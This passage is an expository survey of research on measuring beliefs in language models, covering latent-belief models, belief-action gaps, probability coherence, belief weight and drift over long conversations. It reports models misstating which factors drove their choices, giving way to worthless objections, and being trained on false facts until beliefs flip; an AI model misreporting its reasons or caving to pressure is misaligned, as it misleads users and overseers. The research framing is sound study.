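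Silent calculation also casts doubt on the idea that a model already has a belief-like disposition if it reliably gives the right answer on a first pass. A model that silently does a long calculation is more like a schoolchild who has just finished counting primes than an adult who believes there are no bicycles on the moon without ever having thought about it. The experimenter can still say that the model was disposed to answer "46" before she asked. But as models improve, first-pass answers become weaker evidence of whether a model had that disposition because it already had the answer or because it could work it out.

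How much this matters depends on the question. A model can hardly deduce the depth of a lake if its training never supplied the relevant information, so a correct first-pass answer about Tanganyika, with no hint in the prompt, is still good evidence of a stored fact. A correct first-pass answer about the 46 primes isn't, because a recent model could easily count them in its layers. On compulsory voting, the model might weigh some of the arguments before it produces its first word. Its immediate answer could then be an opinion it has just formed, much like the one Lucy formed when asked about Schroeder, except that the experimenter would have no text showing how it did so.

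## Inferring one belief from many reports and decisions

A model might say that a patient has a 60% chance of having a disease, turn down a bet that would be worth taking at that probability, and then pick "somewhat unlikely" from a list of options. An experimenter who calls one of these answers the model's belief needs a reason for choosing it over the others. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder, who ran the experiment with branching reasoning, infer one number, the latent belief, from some of a model's answers and test whether it predicts the rest. A teacher does something similar when she judges from a whole test how well a pupil understands fractions, then checks whether her judgement predicts the pupil's marks on the next one.

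An agent can fail this test. Wilder describes a completely disordered agent, whose response to one situation gives no information about its response to another. No single number could predict what such an agent will do, so there would be no point in attributing beliefs to it.

### How a latent belief leads to an answer

One of Smolin and Wilder's cases is a 70-year-old man who reports no high blood pressure, diabetes or cardiovascular disease. The model must consider whether he has chronic kidney disease. The latent belief, z, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the model acts as if he has it. The same z influences every answer about him, and chance accounts for the remaining variation.

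When a prompt asks for a probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the number the model states follows a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The mean of this distribution is z, and φ controls how closely the stated numbers cluster around it. The standard deviation is √(z(1 − z) / (φ + 1)). If z is 0.2 and φ is 50, this comes to about 0.056, so the model could easily say 15% in one conversation and 25% in another even if its latent belief hasn't changed.

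When a prompt asks for a decision, such as whether to screen the man for the disease, they use

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means the model chooses to screen, and logit(z) is the log-odds, ln(z / (1 − z)). The number β measures how strongly the decision depends on the belief, and α measures how ready the model is to screen in general. The decision threshold is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to screen or not, which occurs when logit(z) = −α/β. The values of α and β depend only on the prompt, and z depends only on the patient.

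One answer can help predict another. Suppose β is 4 and a patient's z is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. On a prompt with a threshold of 20%, the model would screen 4% of the time if z were 10% and 98% of the time if z were 40%. If it screens, the chance that z is 40% rises to 96%. On another prompt, with a threshold of one third, it would almost never screen if z were 10% and would screen 76% of the time if z were 40%. An observer who saw the model screen on the first prompt should therefore raise the predicted chance of screening on the second from 38% to 73%. Smolin and Wilder make the same kind of inference with more answers and the whole range of z.

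### Why a stronger belief must make action more likely

Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so the model cannot become less likely to screen as its belief grows stronger. Without some restriction of this kind on how z relates to the answers, the decimal digits of z could list all of a model's yes-or-no decisions, as in 0.1011, and a single number would fit any behaviour.

This restriction comes from decision theory. Suppose screening is better than not screening by g points if the patient is ill, and worse by l points if he is not. The expected advantage of screening is zg − (1 − z)l, which rises with z. A rational agent would screen whenever this is positive. An agent that makes mistakes, but chooses an option more often the better it looks, would still screen more often as z increased.

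Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use a more general condition, called cyclic monotonicity, that also covers choices among several options. Suppose a doctor can send a patient home, order a test or start treatment. As her belief in the disease grows, she may order the test more often at first and then less often, as treatment takes over. For a yes-or-no question such as whether the patient is ill, the quantity that must not fall is

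Σ q_a d_a

where q_a is the probability of choosing action a, and d_a is the value of that action if the patient is ill minus its value if he is not. Let d be 0 for sending him home, 0.5 for the test and 1 for treatment. If the doctor's probabilities for the three actions go from (0.8, 0.2, 0) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and then to (0, 0.3, 0.7), the sum rises from 0.1 to 0.45 to 0.85, even though the probability of ordering the test goes up and then down.

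### How well one number predicted the answers

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of their three areas: kidney disease, Werewolf and social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, of which one asked for a numerical probability, two asked the model to choose from five options, such as "somewhat likely", and 13 asked for decisions. In Werewolf, for example, the model had to imagine the game's final vote and say whether it would vote to eliminate a certain player. Every prompt told the model to reason before answering, so the results don't concern first-pass answers.

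The researchers fitted their formulas to most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the answers about probability. Their main score was concordance, a version of AUROC that also works for answers with more than two possible values. As with AUROC, guessing gives 0.5. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60–90% of the variance in the models' answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

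Adding a second latent number for each case, or replacing the formula for decisions with more flexible curves, made almost no difference to the predictions. So one number per case was enough for these 16 answers, though they all concerned the same event.

In a harder test, the researchers no longer gave each prompt its own α and β. They used one formula for all the decisions that came with explicit thresholds, bets or costs:

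logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The new term, τ, is the threshold that the prompt states or implies. With this formula the researchers could, for example, fit α and β to decisions about kidney disease and social science, then predict how a model would bet in Werewolf. The predictions were still highly accurate for the most capable models, but clearly worse than before for weaker ones. The accurate predictions are the study's best evidence that z does more than summarise a model's habits on familiar prompts, because those habits would be little help in predicting a new kind of decision on a new subject.

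To see whether one question could replace the 16 asked about each case, Smolin and Wilder also measured how well a single stated probability predicts decisions. For example, suppose the other answers together predict a decision with a concordance of 0.90, and the stated probability alone reaches 0.87. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the stated probability has 0.37/0.40, or about 92%, of their predictive power. In the best models, the actual share was over 90%. An experimenter with a capable model can therefore get most of z's predictive power from one question, at least on tasks like these and if the model reasons first.

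### One choice framed in three ways

Twelve of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. Each set presented one choice in three ways, as a threshold, as a bet and in terms of how bad each kind of error would be. In the version below, a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and p is the probability that the patient has kidney disease.

| Framing | Instruction | Condition for saying yes |
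|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability is at least 20% | p ≥ 0.2 |
| Bet | Win 4 points if he has the disease, lose 1 if he doesn't | 4p − (1 − p) ≥ 0 |
| Costs | A missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm | 4p ≥ 1 − p |

All three conditions reduce to p ≥ 1/5. In general, if the bet wins r points or loses 1, and a missed case carries r times the penalty of a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

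A model that screens the patient but declines the matching bet may have the same belief in both cases and apply a different threshold to the bet. The table shows how often three invented models would accept a bet that is worth taking at a probability of 20% or more. The first two have a β of 4, and the third has a β of 0.

| Model | z = 10% | z = 25% | z = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 20%, as instructed | 4% | 76% | over 99% |
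| Threshold of 35% | under 1% | 13% | 92% |
| Decision doesn't depend on z | 40% | 40% | 40% |

At a z of 25%, the model with the higher threshold usually turns down a bet it should take. Its decisions still follow its belief, and an observer who knows the threshold can predict them well. The third model's decisions can't be predicted from z at all. If that were true of all its decisions, there would be no reason to say it acted on a belief about the patient. If it were true only of its bets, the model might have a belief that it failed to use when betting.

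Smolin and Wilder found shifted thresholds mainly in weaker models, which often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. They point out that a dislike of risk could explain this shift, so it need not be irrational. The strongest models mostly applied the threshold they were given, regardless of how the prompt expressed it.

### What else the number could be

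The matched framings support the claim that z behaves like a degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that z is a degree of belief. An interpretationist might be satisfied, but a representationalist would want evidence from inside the models, which Smolin and Wilder did not collect.

Another possibility is that z describes the patient more than the model. Rain predicts whether people carry umbrellas, close their windows and cancel picnics, but it is not a belief. Similarly, all 16 prompts contain the patient's age and medical history, which could make the answers agree without any lasting state in the model. The branching experiment partly addresses this concern, because answers from the same branch usually predicted each other better than answers from different branches did.

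Even if z is a belief, the model may have formed it on reading the case. It can't have had a prior belief about this particular 70-year-old man. Before that, it presumably had general information about age and kidney disease and a disposition to apply it. A high concordance therefore shows that a model's answers are consistent with one another, but not how long it has held the view behind them.

The approach also works only for factual questions. No outcome could settle a bet on whether voting should be compulsory. An experimenter could instead ask whether compulsory voting would raise turnout in some country by ten percentage points, but a model's answer might reveal little about whether it favours the policy.

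For a stored fact, such as which of two lakes is deeper, an experimenter can ask about related facts instead of decisions. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) estimates whether a model has a structured belief from its answers about a target fact and its neighbours, which in the lake example might include each lake's maximum depth or its rank among the world's deepest lakes. Suppose a model with a structured belief would answer each of five such questions correctly 95% of the time, and a model without one would do so half the time. If the answers were independent, five correct answers would multiply the odds of a structured belief by (0.95/0.5)⁵, or about 25. The answers are unlikely to be fully independent, since the model could have learned them all from one encyclopedia article, so the true factor would probably be smaller.

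### Whether stated beliefs explain decisions

Yamin and colleagues test the stated probability directly, without inferring a latent belief. They ask a model for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Nobody knows how much weight a model gives to avoiding a false alarm, so about the model's values they assume only that it values outcomes the same way for every patient. Without this assumption, they could explain any pattern of choices by saying that the model preferred a different action for each patient, whatever it believed.

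If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about the diagnosis, its decision should not further help predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives a 20% probability of illness for each of a hundred patients but orders a test for only half of them, and the tested half turn out to be ill more often. The model must have had information that affected its decisions but not its stated probabilities. A model that gave random probabilities and made random decisions would pass this check, so Yamin and colleagues also require a model's decisions to shift in the right direction as its stated probability rises.

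Across four medical settings, they found that the models' decisions contained extra information about the diagnosis, but that the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. This fits well with Smolin and Wilder's result for single stated probabilities, though the two findings are not fully independent, because Wilder co-wrote both papers and both involve medical decisions.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured each model's confidence in the outcomes of 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed it a market price for each question and told it to bet up to $100. A model that puts the probability at 60% should bet on "yes" if the market price is 45% and on "no" if it is 70%. No model chose the side that matched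 its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

The models could mostly do the arithmetic. In a practice round with a fair coin, all but Gemma 2 9B always bet on the correct side. But the real betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate and compare it with the market price, so the model may have arrived at a new belief. The speaker in Jessica Hullman's seminar dialogue says more generally that describing a decision to a model can change the probabilities it works with. The model could also reason before it bet, but one of the two measures of confidence came from the probability of a single letter, "T" or "F", which it had to give without reasoning. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing a first answer with a reasoned one.

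Small random changes in a model's estimate could also reverse a bet when the estimate was close to the market price, but they alone should not make a model bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Something else, such as a preference for "yes" or a tendency to defer to the price, must have pushed the GPT models' bets in a particular direction. Their bets had a correlation of about 90% between two versions of the task that called for different sizes of bet. This consistency looks more like a stable rule that doesn't match the stated confidence than like random behaviour.

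Pal and colleagues also told the models that they could search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. The models generally searched more when they were less confident, but the link was only moderate. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers measured whether it stood by its answer more often when it was more confident. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. GPT-4o was among the most consistent models in this experiment, although it had been among the least consistent when betting, so consistency on one task is a poor guide to consistency on another.

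Pal and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because their measures of confidence are poor or because the models have no fixed confidence at all. They suspect that both explanations are partly right. The gap could also arise if models use a shifted confidence threshold when deciding whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes models whose stated confidence was informative but that kept answering questions when wrong answers carried heavy penalties. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and not answering scores zero, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. A model that always answers is not adjusting for the penalty, but its confidence may still be lower for the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

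These results conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they appear to. Pal and colleagues test whether a model's bet is right given its stated confidence. Concordance measures only whether the model is more likely to act when its belief is stronger, so a model could halve every probability it states and keep a perfect score. The matched framings do test whether the thresholds are right, and the weaker models failed that test too. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study are also newer than any in Pal and colleagues'. However, some of the improvement may come from differences between the tasks, because no one gave the newer models the same bets. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), the stated beliefs of reasoning models also correlated well with the options they then selected.

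### Reasons and moves that don't match

A model's decisions can be predictable even when it misreports what drove them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four families of models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. The researchers estimated how much weight a model gave each attribute, using

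logit(p) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

where p is the probability of choosing option A and d_f is A's advantage over B on attribute f. They treated the attribute with the largest contribution β_f d_f to the predicted choice as its main driver.

The formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute that a model named as most important matched the formula's top attribute only 61.0% of the time. The model and the formula disagreed in 42% of cases when the top two attributes had nearly equal weight, but in 11% when one clearly outweighed the others. For 314 mismatches from three of their experiments, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time. The choice changed in 59% of cases when they removed the formula's top attribute, and in 36% when they removed the one the model had named.

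They call the pattern "superficial belief", because the models act as if they had priorities that they can only partly report. But the prompt gave all the attributes, so the models had no uncertain fact to form a belief about. The study tests how well models can report their priorities in a choice, and a model could do that badly and still state accurate probabilities.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that has to collect a key and pass through a locked door in a small maze. The agent ran on GPT-OSS 20B. They used probes to estimate where the agent took itself to be, and its past moves to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is

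R = max E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)]

where V(a) is the value of the position that the chosen move a leads to, E averages over the agent's possible locations, and the maximum is over all four moves. Suppose the probe gives a 70% chance that the agent is at one spot and a 30% chance that it is at another. Moving right would be worth 1 at the first spot and 0 at the second, and moving up would be worth 0.2 and 0.9. The expected values are 0.70 and 0.41, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.29.

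Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first, so its moves fitted the decoded belief better after reasoning. But that belief had become vaguer, and the accuracy of the probe's best guess at the agent's location fell from 35% before reasoning to 13% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

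But the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Before reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves on new positions, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. A large gap could therefore mean that the researchers had misjudged the agent's goals. A vaguer belief also tends to make the expected values of the four moves more alike, which can shrink the gap by itself. Three examples show a clearer kind of failure. In each, the agent walked into a wall, although the model correctly reported in a separate run that the way was blocked.

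### Whether the probabilities add up

An experimenter can also test stated beliefs against one another. If a model has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, then for any two claims A and B

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths used identities of this kind to test four models in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024). The models' judgements were often incoherent, with systematic errors like those people make. So if incoherence alone ruled out belief, people would not have beliefs either.

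A model's stated probabilities should be somewhat incoherent even if its latent beliefs are coherent. Suppose the stated probabilities of a claim and its negation each have a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, as in the earlier example. If they vary independently, their sum will have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so it will often be 92% or 108%. An experimenter should average over many conversations before concluding that the latent beliefs don't sum to 100%.

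Asking all the questions in one conversation creates a different problem, because the model can see the probabilities it has already given and choose the next one to fit, for example by making the total come to 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, but that models often broke basic rules of probability when they stated their beliefs in separate conversations. For example, the probabilities of rival possibilities didn't add up to 1, or the same event got a different probability when it was described differently. Coherence across separate conversations is therefore better evidence that the model had a belief before it was asked.

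A model's answers can also influence its later answers. *From Drift to Coherence* had models generate a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question. The models' probabilities drifted over the early answers, even though rereading its own guesses gives a model no new information about the question.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far a model's probabilities after seeing evidence depart from those that Bayes' theorem requires, given the model's earlier probabilities. Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly correct updates, while others seemed to lead models to use a rule of thumb. Surprisingly, models often did better on the task with the rules of thumb than with the nearly correct updates.

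This can happen when the inputs to the calculation are wrong. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, and that a symptom appears in 90% of people who have it and 10% of those who don't. If the patient has the symptom, Bayes' theorem gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. But if the symptom in fact appears in 40% of healthy people, the right answer is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32), or 36%. A model that answers 45% contradicts its own estimates but is closer to the truth. The 45% may reflect information that the 10% doesn't. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore reason to distrust some of models' stated probabilities, but it doesn't show that models have no beliefs to act on.

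### Whether models ought to be coherent

Calling a model incoherent is a criticism only if the model should aim for coherence. In *Are language models rational?*, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because the norms of rationality don't apply to it.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model straight out of pretraining is like the toaster in this respect. It is trained to learn how text continues, and its training text contains contradictions. If half the writers in that text say that Tanganyika is deeper and half say that Malawi is, a model that reproduces both claims has done what it was trained to do. But later training can reward truthful answers. They think this can give a model's internal states the aim of being true, and since the truth contains no contradictions,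 norms of coherence then apply. They acknowledge the difficulty that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

To apply the norms to degrees of belief, they need a way to measure them. They define a model's credence in a claim as the probability that it agrees, given that it either agrees or disagrees, in any wording. They suggest that comparing just "Yes" and "No" may be close enough in practice. The definition doesn't require a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1, so a model can have credences and still be incoherent. They also warn that the definition won't work for a model that lies, because it takes the model's answers at face value.

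Their main argument for coherence comes from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that Tanganyika is deeper and also 0.6 that it isn't. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The model's score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52 whether or not Tanganyika is deeper. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would lower it to 0.50 in either case, so the model could become more accurate without knowing whether Tanganyika is deeper. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the facts turn out.

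The argument is persuasive for a system trained only for accuracy, but chatbots have also been trained to reproduce text. Hofweber and colleagues point out that when a chatbot contradicts itself, it may be failing to be truthful or succeeding at reproducing its training data. They propose separating these explanations by pretraining models on text whose coherence the experimenter controls.

They don't think Bayes' theorem is a norm for language models yet, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that cannot perceive the world. This seems too strict for a model that reads a patient's test results or runs a search, since people also learn a great deal from written reports. But if Bayes' theorem is not yet a norm for language models, the departures from it that Chen and colleagues measured are not failures of rationality.

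An experimenter can use coherence as a test without settling this dispute. If a model repeatedly gives a 60% probability that Tanganyika is deeper and a 60% probability that it isn't, no single value of z matches both figures, whether or not the model has broken a rule that applies to it. The experimenter can still test which figure better predicts how much cable the model allots for each dive.

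## Testing how firmly and since when a belief is held

Two instances of a model might both give a 60% probability that Lake Tanganyika is deeper than Lake Malawi, and plan the same dives. If a user then pastes in a survey suggesting that Malawi is deeper, one might drop to 20% and the other only to 55%. Their answers and decisions before the survey can't reveal this difference, so an experimenter has to supply new evidence and see how far each answer moves.

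Firmness might also indicate how long a model has held a belief, because a view it has had since training would presumably survive an objection better than one it formed a moment ago. To check this, researchers need to know when the model acquired the belief, which they can ensure by implanting it themselves.

### Equal predictions, unequal evidence

Suppose an observer knows nothing about a coin and treats every possible bias as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

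p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives a prediction of 2/4, and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, so the prediction is 0.5 either way. If the next 16 tosses produce only 4 heads, the short record becomes 5 heads in 18 tosses and its prediction falls to 6/20, or 0.30. The long record becomes 24 heads in 56 tosses, and its prediction falls only to 25/58, or 0.43.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief. The weight of a belief is the number of new observations that this prediction counts for when the model revises it. To measure the weight, they start a model off with different proportions of heads, π, and follow each with m new tosses in which the proportion of heads is κ. They then fit

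p = c + aπ + Sκ

where p is the new prediction and c is a constant. The slope a measures how much of the old belief remains, and S measures how much the new tosses contribute. The weight is

w = m a / S

For an ideal observer who sees 40 tosses and then 16 more, a is 40/58 and S is 16/58, so w is 40, the number of tosses behind the old belief. If a model saw the same tosses but its a and S were equal, w would be 16, and the model would be giving the first 40 tosses the weight of only 16. A model that pulls all its predictions towards 0.5 shrinks a and S by the same factor, so w doesn't change.

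### What 64 tosses count for

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 64 coin tosses either as a record, which listed every outcome in order, or as a summary, which stated the number of heads and tails. They asked for the prediction in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses and as the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer's belief would have a weight of 64 in all four cases. Without reasoning, none of the models had a weight of 64 in all four, as the results for five of the larger ones illustrate.

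| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they were presented as a record, and of 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

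The researchers also compared cases in which a model's estimates from a record and from a summary were within 0.02 of each other. After 16 more tosses, the two estimates moved by different amounts in five of the six models tested this way. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In the fifth, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Software that condenses a long conversation into a summary could therefore preserve a model's current answer while making it easier or harder to change.

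Three models' predictions for the next outcome hardly responded to the new tosses when the researchers added them to the end of the existing record instead of starting a new line. Stating the new tosses as a count moved the models' estimates about twice as far as listing them.

Li and colleagues argue that the models keep an answer but don't track the evidence behind it, and estimate the answer afresh from the text each time. In one test, they let Llama 3.1 8B process a full record of 64 tosses, but hid the first 48 from the steps after it. The model kept only about a third of the belief's content and weight. If it had stored a running total while reading, hiding the early tosses should have made much less difference.

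Reasoning in writing largely solved the problem. In the three models tested this way, the 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, whereas GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, so its result doesn't show how it would weigh the two forms without reasoning.

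The researchers also steered two small models, editing their activations so that the models made the predictions they would have made after a different record of tosses. The edit survived an unrelated passage about a library, but 16 new tosses removed at least 76% of its effect, while beliefs based on real records kept over 40% of theirs. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, retained the edited belief about as well as a natural one. Changing a model's answer by steering is therefore not enough to show that it holds the new belief as firmly as one based on evidence.

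All these beliefs came from the prompt or from edited activations, not from training. Li and colleagues suggest training two models to make the same prediction, one on examples and the other on the probability itself, and then comparing how fast they revise it. Measuring the weight of a belief about lakes would be harder still, because ten reports that Malawi is deeper may all copy one mistake, whereas coin tosses are independent. It isn't obvious how many observations those reports should count as.

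### Answers that influence the next answer

A model's own earlier answer is part of its context too, although it adds no new information about the subject. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how such an answer affects the next one. He wrote six yes-or-no questions for each of 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to one question, then asked another about the same subject. His measure is the difference

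κ = ℓ(second question | first answer "Yes") − ℓ(second question | first answer "No")

where ℓ is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" and κ no longer has anything to do with coins. A positive value means that the first answer pulls the second towards itself.

In 21 of 22 open models, changing the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. In the other, the smallest Qwen3 model, the average was 71 points. In 15 of the models, a first "Yes" lowered the probability of a second "Yes" more often than it raised it. Some of these reversals may be reasonable, since someone who has called chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But that can't explain why the effect depended on the instructions in one version of Qwen3-4B. A first "Yes" raised the probability of a second "Yes" in 12% of pairs when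 the model was instructed to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and in 81% when it was instructed to be a helpful assistant.

Armstrong found that removing a single direction from each model's activations left at most 17% of the effect. In a few models, removing it also changed many answers to questions asked alone, so the direction seems to contribute to a general tendency to say yes or no. He inserted the first answers himself, and answers that a model generates may have a different effect. Even so, an experimenter who asks several questions in one conversation can't assume that the later answers show what the model would have said at the start.

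Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested what happens when a model sees its earlier answer to the same question. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again, either showing its first answer or replacing it with "xx". The second time, they also told it that another model had agreed, disagreed or given an answer that was hidden. Averaged over these cases, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When it could see its own answer but not the other model's, it never changed its answer, and its confidence in that answer rose by about 21 percentage points.

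In a task where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its correct answers with wrong ones. It changed those 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown. It also didn't seem to treat that answer as evidence. Showing the answer had no effect when they said it came from another model of similar size, although another model's answer should be at least as informative as its own. They conclude that the model tends to stay consistent with itself. If it names Tanganyika and then defends that answer, it may therefore be doing so because it has already answered, not because it was sure beforehand.

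Written reasoning can have a similar effect. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. When these models reasoned first, the probabilities of their answer tokens distinguished correct answers from wrong ones less reliably, even on tasks where reasoning improved accuracy. In one example, a model became steadily more confident that a length was three inches as its reasoning approached that conclusion, though the correct answer was two. By then, a high probability mostly meant that the answer matched the reasoning. Agreement between separately sampled answers remained a good guide to whether an answer was correct. Reasoning may therefore help a model weigh evidence properly when it writes down the evidence, as with the coin, but make it overconfident when it writes down a conclusion.

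### How easily an objection changes an answer

Kumaran and colleagues also measured whether models give way too easily. Suppose a model has confidence p in its answer and hears the opposite from a source that is right with probability r. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should become

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

If a model is 80% confident in an answer and a source that is right 70% of the time gives the opposite answer, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. The model should switch only if the source's reliability is higher than the model's initial confidence.

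Gemma switched much too readily. When it couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice reduced its confidence by an average of 2.6 times as much as it should have. In the example, a drop that large would take the model from 80% to about 37%, so it would change its answer. Supporting advice raised its confidence by about the right amount. Even when told that the other model was right half the time, which makes its advice uninformative on a two-option question, Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below 77%. Above that level, it abruptly became much less likely to switch. GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice.

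A model that has seen a city's latitude in training can therefore lose confidence in it after a single worthless objection. These facts were obscure, and Gemma got only about three-quarters of them right. It would probably be firmer about Tanganyika. But an answer that the model abandons when challenged may still be an old belief. The model may have held it with little confidence, or may have learned to defer to anyone who disagrees.

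Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tried to measure consistency separately from ability. They used multiple-choice questions where any option could be correct, then checked whether a model's belief changed as the text grew longer. Further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent, but larger size alone did not.

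### Long conversations and repeated claims

Longer exposure can change a model's answers without any direct challenge. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after tasks such as debate or reading. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. When the other model used facts to persuade it, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to questions about policies such as gun control, usually toward the views in those texts.

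Models sometimes change an answer for no reason, so not all of these changes are due to the conversation. Judging by Kumaran and colleagues' averages, their model changed its answer about 12% of the time when it could see neither advice nor its first answer. The models in Geng and colleagues' debates also had to argue for an assigned side, which may have influenced what they said afterwards.

To test whether the models' behaviour changed as well as their stated answers, Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which the choice of tool implied a view. After the debates, GPT-5 changed 40.6% of these choices, a lower rate than for its stated answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0%, a higher rate than for its stated answers. When persuasion went on for longer, stated views shifted early and then levelled off, but actions kept changing. An experimenter who stops at the first changed answer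 may therefore underestimate how much a conversation has affected what the model does.

The cause of these shifts is unclear. In a small follow-up, the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its answer 90% of the time, as often as it had with the full text. Like the model whose truth-probe readings reversed after a long conversation about chakras, Grok 4 may have been following the books' general outlook instead of responding to their arguments. The researchers repeated their questions immediately after each task, so they don't know how long the new views would have lasted in the same conversation. A new conversation would not contain the text that caused them.

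Repetition makes statements seem truer to people, even when they know the statements are false, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Griffin and colleagues found the effect in a since-retired OpenAI model. The model rated repeated statements as more likely to be true, but not as more interesting or important, so repetition did not simply raise its ratings on every scale. In another experiment the paper describes, repeated false information made models less certain and could overturn correct answers.

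Training a model on a repeated falsehood can affect every later conversation. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of language models on false versions of well-established facts. Many beliefs flipped abruptly between one saved version of the model and the next, and the false beliefs spread to other prompts, tasks and languages. The researchers interpret the abrupt flips as one belief replacing another, since a general loss of confidence would have been more gradual.

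### Beliefs that researchers implant

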